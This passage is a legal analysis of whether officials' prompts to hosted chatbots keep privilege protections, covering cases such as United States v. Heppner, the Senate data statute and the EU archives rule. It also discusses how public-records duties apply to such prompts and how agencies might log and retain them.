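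Neither reading restrains OpenAI. The clause protects legislators from prosecutors and lawsuits, and a safety reviewer who opens a prompt isn't questioning anyone.

### The archives of the European Union

A protocol to the EU treaties declares the Union's archives "inviolable". The rule is broader than the American privileges because it covers papers whether or not they contain advice. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied it to European Central Bank documents that Slovenian police had seized at Slovenia's central bank. The court ruled that the documents belonged to the Union's archives even though another institution held them, and that the police should have obtained the European Central Bank's agreement or the court's permission.

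The same reasoning would probably protect a Commission draft on a provider's server in Ireland. But EU institutions must also cooperate with national courts. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give a Dutch judge documents for a fraud investigation unless it could show a compelling reason to refuse.

The protocol binds the EU's member states but not the United States. A US court that received a request for a Commission lawyer's prompts might give the rule some weight, but it would apply American law. The protocol also offers little protection if a provider reads text the Commission sent it, because the provider has not seized anything.

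### The US law on Senate data

Section 6628 of title 2 of the US Code specifically covers Senate information held by outside companies. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms*, current to April 2026, a Senate office "shall be deemed to retain possession" of its data even when a company transmits, processes or stores it. The law treats the company as having no possession, custody or control. Investigators who want the data should therefore go to the Senate office, which can raise the Speech or Debate Clause.

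"Senate data" includes metadata, so the law covers records of when an aide used a chatbot as well as the prompts. It applies to providers of "electronic communication" and "remote computing" services. US law defines a remote computing service as one that offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. A hosted chatbot seems to fit that definition, but Congress wrote the provision with email and file storage in mind, and a court might have to decide whether it covers chatbots.

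The protection varies slightly with who arranged the service. If a Senate office engages a provider directly, and either of them promptly objects to a demand on the provider that would reveal Senate data, a court must cancel or modify the demand. The text does not extend this duty to companies that serve the Senate through the Sergeant at Arms, whose office approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT. For those companies, the Senate would need a further argument, though a good one, that a company cannot hand over data the law says it does not possess.

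Under the law, an individual employee counts as a "Senate office", so an aide's personal Claude account might qualify if the aide used it for official work. However, investigators could argue that the chats belong to the aide and not to the Senate.

The law also allows providers to tell a Senate office about a demand for its data despite a secrecy order, but does not require them to. After the senators learned about the subpoenas for their phone records, Congress changed this in November 2025 by making notice compulsory and letting senators sue the government for up to $500,000 per violation. The House voted 427–0 in January 2026 to repeal the right to sue (Bloomberg Law's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026)). The repeal became law on 3 February and also removed the notice requirement. The operative text is now the same as in the January 2024 copy on FindLaw,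 a legal reference site.

Permission to warn is useful only if the provider realises whose account it is. A phone company or chatbot provider that sees an ordinary number or email address may not connect it with the Senate.

Section 6628 does not forbid a provider to read Senate data. OpenAI could store an aide's prompt on its servers in a form its reviewers can read, even though the law treats the prompt as being in the senator's possession. A Senate office that wants to limit this reading needs a contract or a technical barrier.

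### *United States v. Heppner*

Using a chatbot might also forfeit privilege, since a person who shares a confidential communication with an outsider often loses the right to withhold it. The best-known ruling on this concerns a private defendant, Bradley Heppner, a former company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025.

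Heppner's lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged because they contained information from the lawyers and he had written them in order to consult the lawyers. They admitted that they had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled against him at a hearing on 10 February. The written opinion followed on 17 February and gave three reasons why attorney–client privilege did not apply:

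- Claude is not a lawyer, and a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers is not privileged.
- The chats were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy for users said that it collected prompts and answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to others, including government regulators.
- Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Because he had acted without direction from his lawyers, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. It made no difference that he later shared the results with his lawyers. The judge thought this point was perhaps closer than the other two.

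Even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". A separate rule protects "work product", the material that lawyers and their agents prepare for litigation. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

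The judge wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably be said" to have worked like a skilled professional who assists a lawyer, such as the accountant in the 1961 case *United States v. Kovel*. Communications with such a professional can be privileged. An agency's general counsel could try to rely on this reasoning by instructing staff in writing to use an approved chatbot when they prepare questions for the agency's lawyers. But the judge was only describing a possibility, and he would presumably still ask whether the provider's terms kept the chats confidential.

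### How other courts and lawyers see it

In the same month, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, he protected the ChatGPT prompts and answers of a woman representing herself in a civil case as work product, and found that using the tool had not waived the protection.

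The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends *Heppner*, points out that in criminal cases work product has to originate with a lawyer. The civil rule also covers what a party prepares for itself. The woman in Michigan was in effect acting as her own lawyer.

The National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depends on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. This is right about confidentiality, since Rakoff wrote that the chats were unprotected "not merely" because a third party ran the service. However, he also wrote that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough by itself to defeat the claim of attorney–client privilege, so better privacy terms alone would not have saved the claim.

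### Whether officials lose their protection

Most of *Heppner* does not apply to officials. Deliberative process privilege does not require a lawyer, so the first reason does not apply. A negotiated government contract promises more confidentiality than the policy Heppner accepted. An official who discusses a case through a personal account under consumer terms is in a much worse position, particularly if the agency later claims attorney–client privilege.

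The rule for outside consultants is a closer comparison. The Freedom of Information Act exempts memos within and between agencies, and lower courts have often treated a consultant's advice as internal because the consultant is doing an employee's work. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the department had asked the Klamath Tribes for their views on water rights in Oregon, and an association of other water users wanted to see the correspondence. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the association because the Tribes, unlike the typical consultant, had their own interest in the advice and were seeking water at the expense of others.

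If an agency asks Claude about farm subsidies, Anthropic resembles the typical consultant. If the agency asks how to regulate Anthropic, someone seeking the chat log could argue that the company resembles the Tribes. But the Tribes knew what the department was asking and wrote their answers to advance their claim. Nobody at Anthropic has to know about the prompt, and the answer comes from a model that gives similar answers to everyone.

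An agency might do better to argue that a chatbot is a tool, like a word processor on Microsoft's cloud, rather than a consultant. The chat log would then be an internal document, and the agency would not need the consultant rule. In the context of attorney–client privilege, Rakoff rejected a comparison with ordinary software because that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". Deliberative process privilege has no such requirement, so the comparison could still work there.

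| Protection | How it is normally lost | Likely effect of using a hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney–client privilege | Sharing the communication with an outsider | Doubtful under consumer terms, better under a confidential contract |
| Work product | Disclosure to an opponent, or in a way that makes this likely | Usually survives, but uncertain if the opponent runs the chatbot |
| Deliberative process | Authorised release outside the government | Probably survives under a government contract |
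| Speech or Debate Clause | Explicit renunciation, if a member can renounce it at all | Survives |
| EU archives | Consent of the institution | Survives |

The second row could be a problem for a regulator that is suing an AI company. The regulator's lawyers' notes are work product, and storing them with an ordinary provider is unlikely to put them in an opponent's hands. But if the lawyers use the defendant's chatbot, the notes are already on the opponent's computers. The company could hardly argue that this waived protection without admitting that it knew about the notes, and a judge would probably ask how it knew. Another litigant could make the argument without that admission.

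There is too little law to predict whether a judge's drafts in a chatbot would be protected from compelled disclosure. A court could reduce this uncertainty by adopting a rule that drafts in an approved chatbot remain confidential court papers. The rule would help against subpoenas, but it would not stop the provider from reading the drafts.

### Prompts as public records

Officials also have a duty to keep records, and sometimes to publish them. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. His department at first refused to release his whole history because it mixed personal and official chats, but released the official ones when the magazine narrowed its request.

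Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. The prompts were harmless, but the first concerned government policy on AI. OpenAI had an interest in the answer and could see the question before the public did.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the UK's Freedom of Information Act, has long held that the Act can cover official information even in a private email or messaging account. By the same reasoning, a minister could not avoid a request by using a personal ChatGPT account for government business. Departments can withhold material on the development of policy, but in most cases they must weigh this against the public interest in releasing it. Destroying requested information to prevent its release is a crime.

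The US federal rules leave more room for argument. The Federal Records Act covers information that employees create or receive in the course of public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of what the agency did. A request to shorten an email would rarely qualify, but a chat in which an official works out why to reject a company's defence might, particularly if no other document contains the reasoning. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight" if they fail to create records of their dealings with AI.

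The president's records come under a separate law. After reports that President Trump had consulted Grok in the Oval Office, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to him on 28 October. They argued that all prompts the president, his staff and his advisers enter as part of their official duties belong to the United States, and that the White House must preserve both the prompts and the answers. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok.

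The letter relies on the Presidential Records Act, which covers documentary materials that the president and his immediate staff create or receive in the course of their duties. A prompt about a military operation fits that definition well. But the letter's signers are in the minority and can't force the White House to comply. They want the records partly because the owner of a chatbot could use it to influence the president.

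### Why the government needs its own copy

Zero retention makes the record-keeping problem worse. If the provider erases an exchange as soon as it has answered, and the official closes the window without saving it, no record remains. The agency may have protected its deliberation from the provider but broken public records law.

| | Government keeps no copy | Government keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|
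| **Provider keeps no copy** | Nobody can reconstruct the exchange | Requests go to the government, which can claim its privileges |
| **Provider keeps a copy** | The agency may have to ask the company for its own records | Outsiders can try either source |

In the top right combination, the agency can meet both duties. It can give the relevant chats to an auditor, release what the law requires and withhold the rest. In the bottom left, an agency investigating the provider might have to ask the provider to find the agency's prompts. The provider could learn from the request which conversations the agency considers important.

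Agencies usually keep a copy by sending all prompts through software they run, which records each exchange before passing it on. The record should include the answer, the time, the model's name and version, and any documents the software attached. Without the version, nobody could later test whether the model in use at the time gave slanted answers. Storage is cheap. A legislature whose 2,000 staff send 6.6 million prompts a year in total, at about 1,400 tokens per exchange, would generate roughly 37 gigabytes of text a year, which would fit on a phone.

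A complete log has its own dangers because administrators could read it, hackers could steal it, and opponents could demand it. Investigators obtained Heppner's chats from his home rather than from Anthropic. Officials may also ask fewer questions if they know the office records every one.

An agency can limit these dangers by basing how long it keeps a chat on the chat's content. It could delete requests to polish an email after a few weeks and keep chats that explain a decision for as long as it would keep a memo on the same subject. A court could store prompts about a draft ruling with the judge's other working papers and destroy them on the same schedule. If a lawsuit or records request is pending, the office has to stop deleting the relevant chats, as Wang's order required of OpenAI.
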